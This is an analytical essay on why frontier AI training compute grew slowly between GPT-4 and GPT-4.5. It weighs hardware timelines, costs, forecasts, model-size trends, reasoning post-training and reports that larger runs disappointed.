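Those who wait also benefit from better software. Between January and December 2024, software improvements alone raised the 16-bit figure in the same benchmark from 34% to 54%. A cluster of H100s could therefore do nearly 60% more training at the end of the year than an identical cluster at the start.

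A new chip generation makes a cluster with the same number of chips about three times as fast. Had OpenAI replaced GPT-4's A100s one for one with H100s and trained for as long, it would have reached about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over three times GPT-4's total. A tenfold increase in training compute also takes several times as many chips, along with the money, buildings and electricity they require.

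Nesov estimates the full cost of a 100,000-H100 system at $4 to 5 billion, or about $45,000 a chip. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 on the same basis and is 2.5 times as fast, so each dollar buys about twice the speed. The planned Abilene cluster would cost $22 to 28 billion, and most of its tenfold gain in speed would come from spending five or six times as much.

Patel and Nishball found that the total cost of owning a GB200 chip was 1.6 times that of an H100, whose price had fallen by then. A chip 2.5 times as fast would therefore give only about 1.6 times as much speed per dollar, assuming developers can run it as efficiently as the H100.

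Electricity is the other large constraint. An H100 draws 700 watts, and each Blackwell chip in a GB200 draws 1,200. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts in a cluster of 100,000 H100s and 480 megawatts in a cluster of 400,000 Blackwells. Developers can get chips within a few months if a supplier has them, but they also need a site with that much power, or have to build one.

Without growing budgets, the chip cycle would rarely produce large steps in compute. Nesov calculates that at the present pace a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and he doubts anyone will pay for the 2030 system unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, he expects compute to grow only 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper. A tenfold step would then take almost seven years.

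### The parts of an interval

The dates of the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 runs make it possible to split each interval between releases into three parts.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the old model to start of the new run | 23.5 months | 14 months |
| Training run | 3 months | 4 months |
| Post-training, safety testing and release | 7 months | 5.5 months |
| Total | 33.5 months | 23.5 months |

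GPT-4.5's training run could have started or ended a month or two earlier or later, but the pattern would be the same. Preparation was the longest part of both intervals. The second interval was ten months shorter, and nearly all of that difference came from shorter preparation.

To prepare, a developer first has to order the chips, often before they are in volume production, and then wait its turn for delivery. For GPT-4.5, this step overlapped with work on GPT-4, which was still in post-training and safety testing when the first H100 systems shipped in October 2022. OpenAI therefore didn't need to wait for GPT-4's release before ordering H100s. Nvidia named OpenAI as an H100 customer in March 2023, which suggests that it ordered them before the release.

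The chips then need a building with power, cooling and a network. Engineers have to connect 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Operators then run the machines hard to find the faulty ones, and researchers adapt their training software to the new hardware. GPT-3.5 was the test run for GPT-4. This stage can take a long time. In 2025, problems with GB200 racks left customers with chips they still couldn't use for the largest training runs.

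The time between the end of training and release depends much less on hardware. A faster cluster wouldn't have shortened GPT-4's seven months by much, because people had to study the model and decide what to change.

### Why not just train for longer?

A developer with too few chips could in principle compensate by training for longer. In August 2022, Epoch AI published a model of how long a training run can sensibly last.

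Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and needs its model by a fixed date. The longer it waits before buying chips, the more speed it gets for its money, but the less time it has left to train. If speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate of g a year, and the run starts at time S and ends at time T, the training compute is proportional to

(T − S) × e^(gS)

Waiting slightly longer raises the second factor by a proportion g per year and lowers the first by a proportion 1/(T − S). The two effects cancel when T − S = 1/g, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips. Epoch AI estimated g at 0.281, which makes the longest worthwhile run about 3.6 years, or 43 months. Waiting also brings better algorithms and larger budgets, whose growth rates add to g. Including all three lowers the limit to 5.4 months.

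Real developers don't seem to plan this way. Chips improve in jumps, so waiting two months usually doesn't get a developer a better one. A company also keeps its chips when a run ends and can use them for the next one, which makes buying late less costly than it is in the model. In 95 past runs from Epoch AI's data, the average run used a chip that had been out for about two and a half years. The longest run lasted six months, which is beyond the strictest limit. Epoch AI's researchers have since said that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during a run against the disadvantages of releasing late, though they still expect runs to stay under about a year.

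The disagreement about the limit matters little for explaining the lull, because GPT-4.5's run probably took between three and five and a half of the 23.5 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had finished the run in two weeks, as it did with GPT-3's, the model would have come out in about November 2024, still 20 months after GPT-4.

A longer run on the old chips wouldn't have helped either. GPT-4's cluster took about 95 days to train GPT-4, so a run with ten times the compute would have taken about 950. Even if OpenAI had started that run when GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, it would have ended in the spring of 2025, after GPT-4.5 was released.

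## The case that the lull was on schedule

OpenAI could not have reached ten times GPT-4's compute sooner by running the same cluster for longer, so it had to wait for new hardware. Some people who follow the industry think that developers kept scaling up about as fast as anyone could build the clusters, and that this wait fully explains the lull in the two years after GPT-4.

Patel and Nishball, who blamed the stagnation on a lack of larger training runs, explained in June 2024 why those runs were slow to come. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and no single data-centre building had room for a new cluster that size. Companies were therefore spreading chips across several buildings on one campus, and xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 building projects large enough for such a cluster, which suggests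 that the industry had not given up on scale.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a more general argument the following month in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*. He said that models were still improving exponentially with scale, but that "you only get to sample it every couple of years", because it takes that long to build a supercomputer and train a model on it. In mid-2024 OpenAI had only just started training a much larger model, so the lack of a release was little evidence of how good that model would be.

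Scott had an interest in the answer because he had played a key role in Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Says AI Progress Not Slowing Down, It's Just Warming Up*. He also couldn't say when the next model would arrive or exactly how good it would be. But Microsoft built OpenAI's supercomputers, so he was well placed to know how long that takes. He told Sequoia Capital that a training system takes a few years to build, whereas operators can upgrade the machines that run finished models by swapping racks.

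### What a hundredfold step requires

Josh You of Epoch AI thought it unrealistic to increase training compute a hundredfold every two years, which requires tenfold growth each year, and told Transformer that even a hundredfold increase every three years would need an ambitious fivefold growth each year. The field had been growing at about that fivefold rate, so anyone who expected a successor to GPT-4 with a hundred times the compute by March 2025 was expecting about twice the usual growth every year. GPT-4.5 was still a few months late by the usual trend, so You's arithmetic explains most of the wait, but not all.

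You also compared the number of chips such a run would need with the number OpenAI had. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes, at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 50 times GPT-4's total, would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". It also needed chips to test ideas and to run its models for users, and one estimate puts running models for users at 44% of its compute.

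The full hundredfold step would take about 800,000 H100s running for months, more than OpenAI owned or rented in total. That is enough to explain why OpenAI did not train a model of that size in early 2025, without assuming diminishing returns.

Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, thought people were dismissing pretraining before the new clusters had produced anything. He wrote on X that projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and xAI's Colossus 2 would take time to reach 100 times GPT-4's compute. In a February 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant said that no language model 100 times GPT-4's size existed yet because data centres powerful enough to train one were only then coming online, and expected such a model in 2026.

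Pandey and You were explaining a delay that had already happened, and almost any delay can look normal in hindsight. OpenAI's plans and forecasts made before the outcome was known are better tests of whether the lull was on schedule.

### When OpenAI started work on GPT-4.5

In OpenAI's recorded discussion of GPT-4.5's training from April 2025, one participant said that the project had started "basically two years ago or so" and that the team knew a big new cluster was coming, according to Deciphr AI's machine-made notes, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. That puts the start around April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. The notes also quote a participant as saying that work started about a year before training began. Epoch AI thinks the training run likely began in May 2024, which would put the start of work around May 2023.

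OpenAI does not seem to have stopped pursuing scale after GPT-4. Over the following year, the team tested its ideas at increasing sizes to check that improvements in small models carried over to large ones, and did several large trial runs. Researchers and system engineers began designing the model and its computing system together six to nine months before the final training run.

Even then, no single cluster was large enough. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in the excerpts in *GPT 4.5* that the team had to train across several clusters, which it could not have done with exactly the software it used for GPT-4. This suggests that OpenAI started as soon as it could assemble enough chips, without waiting for one finished site. The schedule is also less rigid than it looks if developers can join clusters, because they don't have to wait for the first giant one to open.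 Better software might have allowed an earlier start.

Another participant said that OpenAI was largely short of compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 on, data became the tighter limit in some respects. The compute shortage supports the schedule view of the lull, but the later shift toward data makes that view less useful for predicting later models, because new chips don't relieve a shortage of text.

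A press article quoted on LifeArchitect's *GPT 5* page is harder to fit with this case. In it, people with knowledge of the matter say that Microsoft had expected OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, around mid-2024, and that at least two large training runs fell short of researchers' hopes. The model became GPT-4.5, which came out more than half a year after Microsoft's expected date. A run that started in May 2024 could not have produced a finished model by mid-2024, so Microsoft was either counting on an earlier run or being unrealistic. If an earlier run did fail, OpenAI already had enough chips to attempt one, so hardware explains less of the delay. However, the sources are anonymous, and the quoted passage doesn't date the runs.

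### The forecast of December 2025

In mid-2024, a Reddit user called dogesator predicted that GPT-4.5 would come out within a few months and GPT-5 around December 2025. The forecast for GPT-5 had three supports:

- GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, and another 33 months would end in December 2025.
- Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said that models with PhD-level intelligence in some areas were about a year and a half away.
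- Supplies of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, would not increase much until early 2025, so nobody could build a large enough cluster before then.

dogesator admitted that the 33-month gap was a single data point and gave more weight to Murati's remark, and to the fact that the waits between whole-number models had never become shorter. Another user asked whether competition and OpenAI's larger staff would bring the date forward. dogesator thought not, because OpenAI would have planned around fixed dates for chip shipments and server construction. Extra people and better research would make GPT-5 more capable, but it would still come out at the same time.

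| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, date | Within a few months, later "around" the end of 2024 | 27 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5, compute | About 15 times GPT-4 | About 10 times, with a range of 5 to 19 |
| GPT-5, date | Around December 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5, compute | About 100 times GPT-4 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |

The forecast was fairly accurate if judged by the release of the model named GPT-5. Counting exactly 1,020 days from GPT-4 gives 28 December 2025, and GPT-5 came out 143 days earlier. At the start of 2024, the median date on prediction markets was around September 2024, 11 months too early. dogesator missed by less than five months, but had about half a year more information than the markets.

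The same forecast failed on compute. dogesator took a full step in the GPT series to mean a hundredfold increase, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-5 used perhaps a tenth of that or less. After its release, You told Transformer that he expected no new pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. dogesator had expected the date to stay fixed while the model got better, but the date was nearly right only because OpenAI gave the name to a smaller model and put off the larger training run.

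According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, Mark Chen said GPT-4.5 matched what OpenAI had expected of a model with that name, with ten times the compute. Months before the release, dogesator had used the name for a tenfold step. Both are reasons to doubt that GPT-4.5 is a similar case of choosing the name to fit the model.

The forecast for GPT-4.5 is more impressive because it used evidence about a particular cluster. dogesator cited SemiAnalysis's satellite images of an OpenAI site planned for 100,000 to 120,000 H100s, about 60% finished by mid-June 2024, and guessed that OpenAI had begun training on 50,000 to 66,000 chips around May and would continue on the full cluster from July or August for a couple more months. Epoch AI later estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and lasted from May to September. It also used satellite images,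 so the two estimates aren't fully independent. Still, someone outside OpenAI had worked out the run's size and timing during it.

### Other forecasts from before the outcome

Several other people estimated about the same release date for GPT-5. In *Pushing the Frontier* (2024), Pike quoted an estimate from a June interview that new large pretraining runs take about three years to turn into released models. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, Pike first expected GPT-5 in early 2026, then moved the date towards the end of 2025 because of Murati's remark.

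*Addressing doubts of AI progress*, a LessWrong post from around January 2025, calculated that a gap after GPT-4 as long as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would end in December 2025, and said the first clusters of GPT-5 scale would likely arrive later in 2025. At about the same time, a commenter on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge objected to a post speculating that OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 and was keeping it private. The commenter pointed out that fewer than 24 months had passed since GPT-4, compared with 33 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that nobody expected a cluster of GPT-5 scale until at least mid-2025.

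These four confirmations overlap, since each draws on the 33-month gap, Murati's remark or the same news about clusters, and some use nearly identical arguments. The commenter also noted that extending the growth in the intervals would give a wait of about 60 months. A forecaster using that method would have called almost any delay normal.

In early 2025, another LessWrong participant reached a similar date for GPT-5 without using the intervals at all. The calculation went through the hardware step by step:

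1. A hundredfold successor to GPT-4 needs about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. About 200,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks could do that in four months.
3. Nvidia would start shipping the racks in bulk in early 2025.
4. OpenAI might install them as quickly as xAI had installed its own cluster.
5. Four months of pretraining and one of post-training would then end in November 2025.

At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, 200,000 chips would do 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, so the arithmetic works. Nvidia also delivered Blackwell chips in large numbers in early 2025. The plan broke down at the fourth step, since nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks by August, according to Patel and Nishball. Even when it fails, a forecast built this way is more useful than an average of past gaps, because anyone can see which step went wrong and add the delay.

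### Enough machines to serve the model

Nesov argues that a developer needs enough chips to train a model and enough new scale-up systems to run it for customers, and that getting the scale-up systems takes longer.

A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across several, and those chips exchange results for every word the model writes. The links inside a scale-up system are fast enough for this, but those between systems are much slower. The provider also needs a minimum number of chips to keep the model in memory, and pays for all of them even if few people are using it. An H100 server has about 0.6 terabytes of memory, a B200 server 1.4, a GB200 rack 14, and the later GB300 rack 20.

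GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.8 terabytes, or the memory of three H100 servers. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in compute evenly between a larger model and more training text, the model and the text each grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2-fold. The new model would have 5.7 trillion parameters and fill nine H100 servers, but it would fit in one GB200 rack with more than half the memory left for users' conversations. With a hundredfold increase in compute, the model would grow tenfold to 18 terabytes, which is too large for a GB200 rack and would fill nearly all the memory of a GB300 rack.

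Limited memory therefore makes large models slower and more expensive to run more than it rules them out. If the reported size of GPT-4 is right, OpenAI must already have split it across several servers. But the cost and delay grow with the size of the model, and chatbot customers will not wait long for an answer.

Nesov then adds up the delays. Cloud companies offer a new system to the public six to nine months after the first deliveries, and installing enough systems for a large user base takes another 12 to 18 months, for a total of 18 to 27 months. Until then, developers can use the new machines to run smaller models designed for the old ones, or to train large models that they can barely afford to offer.

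Significant cloud access to GB200 racks began around spring 2025, so there should be enough of them for a very large flagship between spring and autumn 2026. Nesov cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity to serve its users in September 2025. The known GB200 sites available to it, in Abilene and in Microsoft's new data centres, totalled about half a gigawatt. Most users would therefore have had to rely on older machines, and Nesov concludes that OpenAI had to make GPT-5 small enough to run on them.

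This helps explain, as the training schedule does not, why OpenAI trained a model with about ten times GPT-4's compute but returned to a smaller one six months later. The larger model, GPT-4.5, was the kind that Nesov describes, trained on H100s before anyone had enough racks to serve it cheaply, and OpenAI charged a high price for it.

The argument is much less relevant to the narrow lull, which ended before the racks were in use. Nesov inferred it from the machines' specifications and the dates they were built, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Nesov made the argument in late 2025, when GPT-5's size was already a puzzle.

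But it does commit him to dates for later models. He expected OpenAI's constraint to ease in 2026, possibly late in the year. Google should follow a different timetable because it makes its own chips. Its Trillium TPU systems, with 8 terabytes of memory each, became generally available in December 2024. Nesov guessed that Gemini 3 Pro might be the first Google model to rely on them, and he expected the next version, with 49 terabytes, to be ready for Gemini 4 in 2026. Nvidia's planned system with 147 terabytes, due in the second half of 2027, might not enable larger flagship models until 2029.

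### Why were there so few models in between?

A wait for a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute is easy to defend on these grounds, but it is harder to explain why OpenAI released no model with three times GPT-4's compute in 2023 or 2024, and why other leading developers released few such models.

At 4- to 5-fold growth a year, training compute triples in eight to ten months, so a model trained with three times GPT-4's compute was due by the end of 2023. A cluster with as many H100s as GPT-4's had A100s could have trained it. Yet GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in the following year, probably took less than twice GPT-4's compute.

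Patel and Nishball themselves give some evidence that the schedule alone doesn't explain the lull. In the same June 2024 article, they say that OpenAI had obtained more compute since GPT-4 and had mostly used it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, which was a choice about how to use chips it already had.

Defenders of the schedule can answer that developers scale up in large steps, rather than training a slightly larger model whenever they have slightly more chips. OpenAI had always done so, and Chen's account of the naming shows that it planned in factors of ten. A threefold run would also have competed with the larger project for people. One member of the team says in Deciphr AI's notes that GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. If so, a middle-sized model would probably have delayed the big one, for an improvement that customers might hardly have noticed.

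That answer is plausible for OpenAI, but it replaces a hardware limit with a judgement about where to use scarce people and chips. It is less plausible for the rest of the industry, since every leading developer would have had to be saving its effort for a big step at the same time.

Nesov's argument about serving does not fill the gap either. With the same even split, a model with three times GPT-4's compute would have about 1.7 times as many parameters. Holding it would take five H100 servers instead of three, so it would be more expensive to run than GPT-4 but far from unaffordable.

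## The case that developers had other reasons not to scale up

Leading developers released almost no models with about three times GPT-4's compute in 2023 or 2024. Hardware can't explain this, so they must have had other reasons.

Some people think larger training runs still brought the usual improvement, but that companies got more from their chips by using them for something else. Others think larger runs no longer improved models enough to repay their cost. Either account would explain why a company declined to train a bigger model, but they lead to different forecasts. If the first is right, companies will return to larger runs once the other use of their chips loses its advantage, whereas if the second is right, they have no reason to return.

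### Why models became smaller

In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the leading models had shrunk since GPT-4. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the earlier growth had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

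The two companies don't publish these numbers, so Erdil inferred them mainly from speed and price. A smaller model runs on fewer chips, which makes it faster and cheaper. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using Epoch AI's model of serving costs, he concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, give or take a factor of two.

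He gave four reasons for the change, starting with demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, companies had far more users than they had planned for. A company trains a model once but pays to run it for every word it generates. When running costs are a large part of the total, it makes sense to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal if training were the only cost. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, often by training on text that the larger one wrote. Erdil thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

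Developers had also switched from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so they used the same compute to train a smaller model on more text.

Developers used to consider a model fast enough if it wrote at about the pace people read. But a reasoning model may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, so the cost and speed of each token matter much more.

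Erdil's last reason was synthetic data, meaning training text that models write. A developer can use a lot of compute to produce better text and then train a model on it, which raises total compute without requiring a larger model.

Separate evidence suggests that demand for cheaper models affected OpenAI's plans early. According to The Information, its engineers began work in late 2022 on a model code-named Arrakis that would run ChatGPT at a lower cost. That work was already under way when the lull after GPT-4's release began, but OpenAI scrapped the launch by mid-2023 because the model was less efficient than the company had hoped.

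Erdil's reasons explain smaller models better than they explain the lull in training compute, because a developer can still use a lot of compute by training a small model on a great deal of text. Meta's Llama 3 405B has under a quarter of GPT-4's parameters, but *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times parameters times tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, about 1.7 times GPT-4's total.

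A small model can use much more pretraining compute only by training on much more text. A model with 200 billion parameters would have to process about 170 trillion tokens to use ten times GPT-4's compute, which is 11 times as many tokens as Llama 3 405B was trained on. A model that used only some of its parameters for each token would need even more. There is not enough good text for either. A company that wanted a small main model to keep running costs down therefore had little use for a tenfold pretraining run, unless it planned to distill the resulting model into a smaller one.

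Distillation also makes the lull hard to measure. If a company trains a large model only to produce text for a small one, the usual count for the small model leaves out the compute for the large one. Epoch AI itself raises this problem. Some of the lull may reflect uncounted large training runs whose models customers never used.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers could switch scaling laws only once and he doubted that demand would jump so fast again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that. GPT-4.5 very probably had more parameters than GPT-4, but in September 2025 Epoch AI was still describing developers as focused on relatively small models, so his first forecast was probably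 too early.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI tried to explain why OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let them gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute.

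Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

Tripling pretraining spending from $200 million would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training spending from $2 million would cost another $4 million. If the two bring a similar improvement, a sensible company would scale up post-training first.

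Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the size of the saving depends on the test. The $200 million figure is also probably too low. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less.

This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and get both improvements. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Developers have to run many experiments before they can scale up post-training, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a large model. They also need a lot of high-quality post-training data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller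 model and released the result in August 2025.

Epoch AI is less convinced than Erdil that running costs were important. OpenAI could have avoided high running costs by training a larger model and distilling it into a cheap one. But it would have had to train the larger model first, so this route would have been slow too.

Developers could save on the final run and still spend more overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even if GPT-4.5's run cost $500 million, that would have been a tenth of the 2024 total. Josh You told Transformer that companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a large run.

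Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, gave much the same explanation the day after GPT-4.5's release. According to Axios, he wrote that the reasoning model o1 was better on most problems, so pretraining wasn't the best place to spend compute in 2025. But he added that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". With log-linear returns, each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A tenfold increase is cheap for a company spending $2 million and very expensive for one spending $200 million. On Epoch AI's illustrative numbers, reasoning would catch up after two tenfold increases. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it thought such growth couldn't last much more than another year.

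McGrew had a stake in GPT-4.5, since OpenAI lists him among the executives behind it. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, had no such stake but said much the same to Kahn (2025) in *The $19.6 billion pivot*. Wolf thought there was "lower hanging fruit" in reasoning models and expected the industry to concentrate on them for the next year.

This account explains 2025 much better than 2023. Reasoning became a practical alternative around September 2024, when GPT-4.5's training run was already ending, so its appeal as an alternative can't have delayed that run. But Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had developed the reasoning approach over the previous one and a half to two years, so the work could have slowed scaling by taking up researchers' time from 2023. His account conflicts at least partly with that of the GPT-4.5 team members who said the model took almost all of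 OpenAI's effort.

A staff shortage also seems an unlikely reason for OpenAI to have skipped a middle-sized model. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, said in April 2025 that retraining GPT-4 would probably take only five to ten people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with many of the methods it developed for GPT-4.5. By the time it trained GPT-4o, OpenAI could probably have managed a run two or three times the size of GPT-4o's without a huge team, so running costs are the more likely reason it didn't.

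### Reports that larger runs were disappointing

The evidence that larger training runs stopped producing worthwhile gains begins with press reports from late 2024. In a November article reprinted by NDTV, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion, the future GPT-4.5, in September. Two people familiar with the matter said the model had missed the company's performance target. In late summer it was still failing on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because it had too little code to train on.

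Other companies had similar trouble. Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, and one person said it beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. By October, Anthropic had removed a promise to release the model from parts of its website. So few middle-sized models may have appeared because developers trained some and decided not to sell them.

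The reports are harder to interpret when they compare Orion with earlier models. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the November coverage, anonymous staff said Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. This was to be expected, because GPT-4 had 70 times GPT-3's compute and Orion had about ten times GPT-4's, which is a little over half as large a step on a logarithmic scale.

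Bloomberg's sources considered Orion a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. This is a fairer comparison, because both were half steps in OpenAI's numbering. It is also the most damaging of the anonymous claims, though it describes a model that was still in post-training.

Seetharaman (2024), in the December Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, added cost as a reason. Her article was also the source of the claims that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024 and that at least two large runs had fallen short. Six months of training could cost about half a billion dollars, according to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. Her sources said that Orion was at best better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. They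 also blamed a shortage of good training data, which OpenAI was trying to fix by having human experts and AI systems write more.

Chen disputed what the restarts meant. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops a run, studies what is going wrong and starts again, and that it did so with GPT-4 and the reasoning models too. If he is right, restarts were a normal part of the schedule and lengthened the earlier gaps too.

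Kahn drew the strongest conclusion, writing in Fortune two days before GPT-4.5's release that OpenAI's strategy of pretraining ever larger models had stopped working. Two former employees told him that Orion was originally meant to be GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI downgraded the name when it saw the results. But the name GPT-4.5 fits OpenAI's convention for a tenfold increase in scale, so the name is weak evidence that the results disappointed OpenAI.

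### GPT-4.5 after its release

GPT-4.5's training run went badly at first. According to a speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, the completion date on the team's tracker was initially about two years away and moved closer as engineers fixed problems during training. Deciphr AI's notes describe how one bug, in a simple summation in the widely used software library PyTorch, had caused a series of apparently unrelated faults.

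OpenAI also had trouble measuring progress. It tested experimental models on its own private code, which it assumed they had never seen, but Patel and colleagues report that some of this code had been copied from public sources. OpenAI had taken improvements on the test as a sign that the model was learning to generalize, when the gains came partly from memorization.

GPT-4.5 was expensive. The table compares its price, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page, with the prices Erdil gives for the older models. The compute estimates come from earlier sections.

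| Model | Price per million output tokens | Training compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | 1× |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | about 1× |
| GPT-4o | $10 | about 1.8× |
| GPT-4.5 | $150 | about 10× |

GPT-4.5 was a better model than GPT-4o, but it cost customers 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. It also scored almost 18 points higher on hard science questions, and human testers preferred its answers in 57 to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of request. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, it scored 38%, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4o and 61% for the small reasoning model o3-mini.

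According to Fortune (2025), Altman warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", and the accompanying technical paper at first described it as not a frontier model, a line OpenAI deleted within hours. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a Claude Sonnet model that Anthropic had trained with far less compute. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

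Some users were much happier with GPT-4.5. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that it was about 20% better at extracting information from very large sets of documents, and that banks and law firms would pay five or ten times more for that. Members of the GPT-4.5 team later said that people had liked it much more than the team had expected.

On 14 April 2025, 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. It set the shutdown for 14 July and recommended GPT-4.1 as a replacement, according to a notice quoted in *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025). OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $2 for GPT-4.1. It had warned at launch that it might not keep offering the larger model, but some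 customers were still upset. VentureBeat quoted an X post in which a software company's co-founder said that GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3 were the models he used most.

OpenAI spent two years on GPT-4.5 and withdrew it from its API four and a half months after releasing it. It would have kept the model there if enough developers had been willing to pay what it cost to run.

### An engineer's case against giant runs

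Glenn Lockwood helped design large training clusters at Microsoft and supported the training of a very large model there. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) presents GPT-4.5 as an expensive lesson and concludes that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". He writes that Microsoft built a huge supercomputer for GPT-4's successor, and that OpenAI used all of it to train a model that "wasn't very good".

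Keeping a large training run going also takes a lot of labour. The chips, network cards and software are all new at once, so engineers meet faults that nobody has documented, and specialists have to watch the run day and night for months. A fault can also ruin the model, and the company may only find out after paying for weeks of chip use.

Lockwood also estimates how many chips GPT-4.5 needed to answer a single request. He assumes that GPT-4o fitted in one server with eight H100s and that OpenAI made the same profit margin on both models. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token, so he concludes that it needed 15 servers, or 120 chips. The estimate is rough because price also depends on how long the chips spend on each token, and OpenAI may have set a high price to discourage use while it was short of chips.

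Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model had a far warmer reception. Microsoft hadn't mentioned building a second giant supercomputer, so Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained the model on an older, smaller one. He says the scaling laws failed at this point. But the laws predict test loss, and he gives no evidence that GPT-4.5's loss missed OpenAI's projection. His evidence instead shows that customers were less willing to pay for the improvement than expected.

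Companies were still building giant clusters in 2025, which seems to count against his argument, but he attributes this mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site of its Fairwater supercomputer in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4's release, and construction would last into 2026. A company that orders a cluster in one year can't know what the best way to train models will be three years later.

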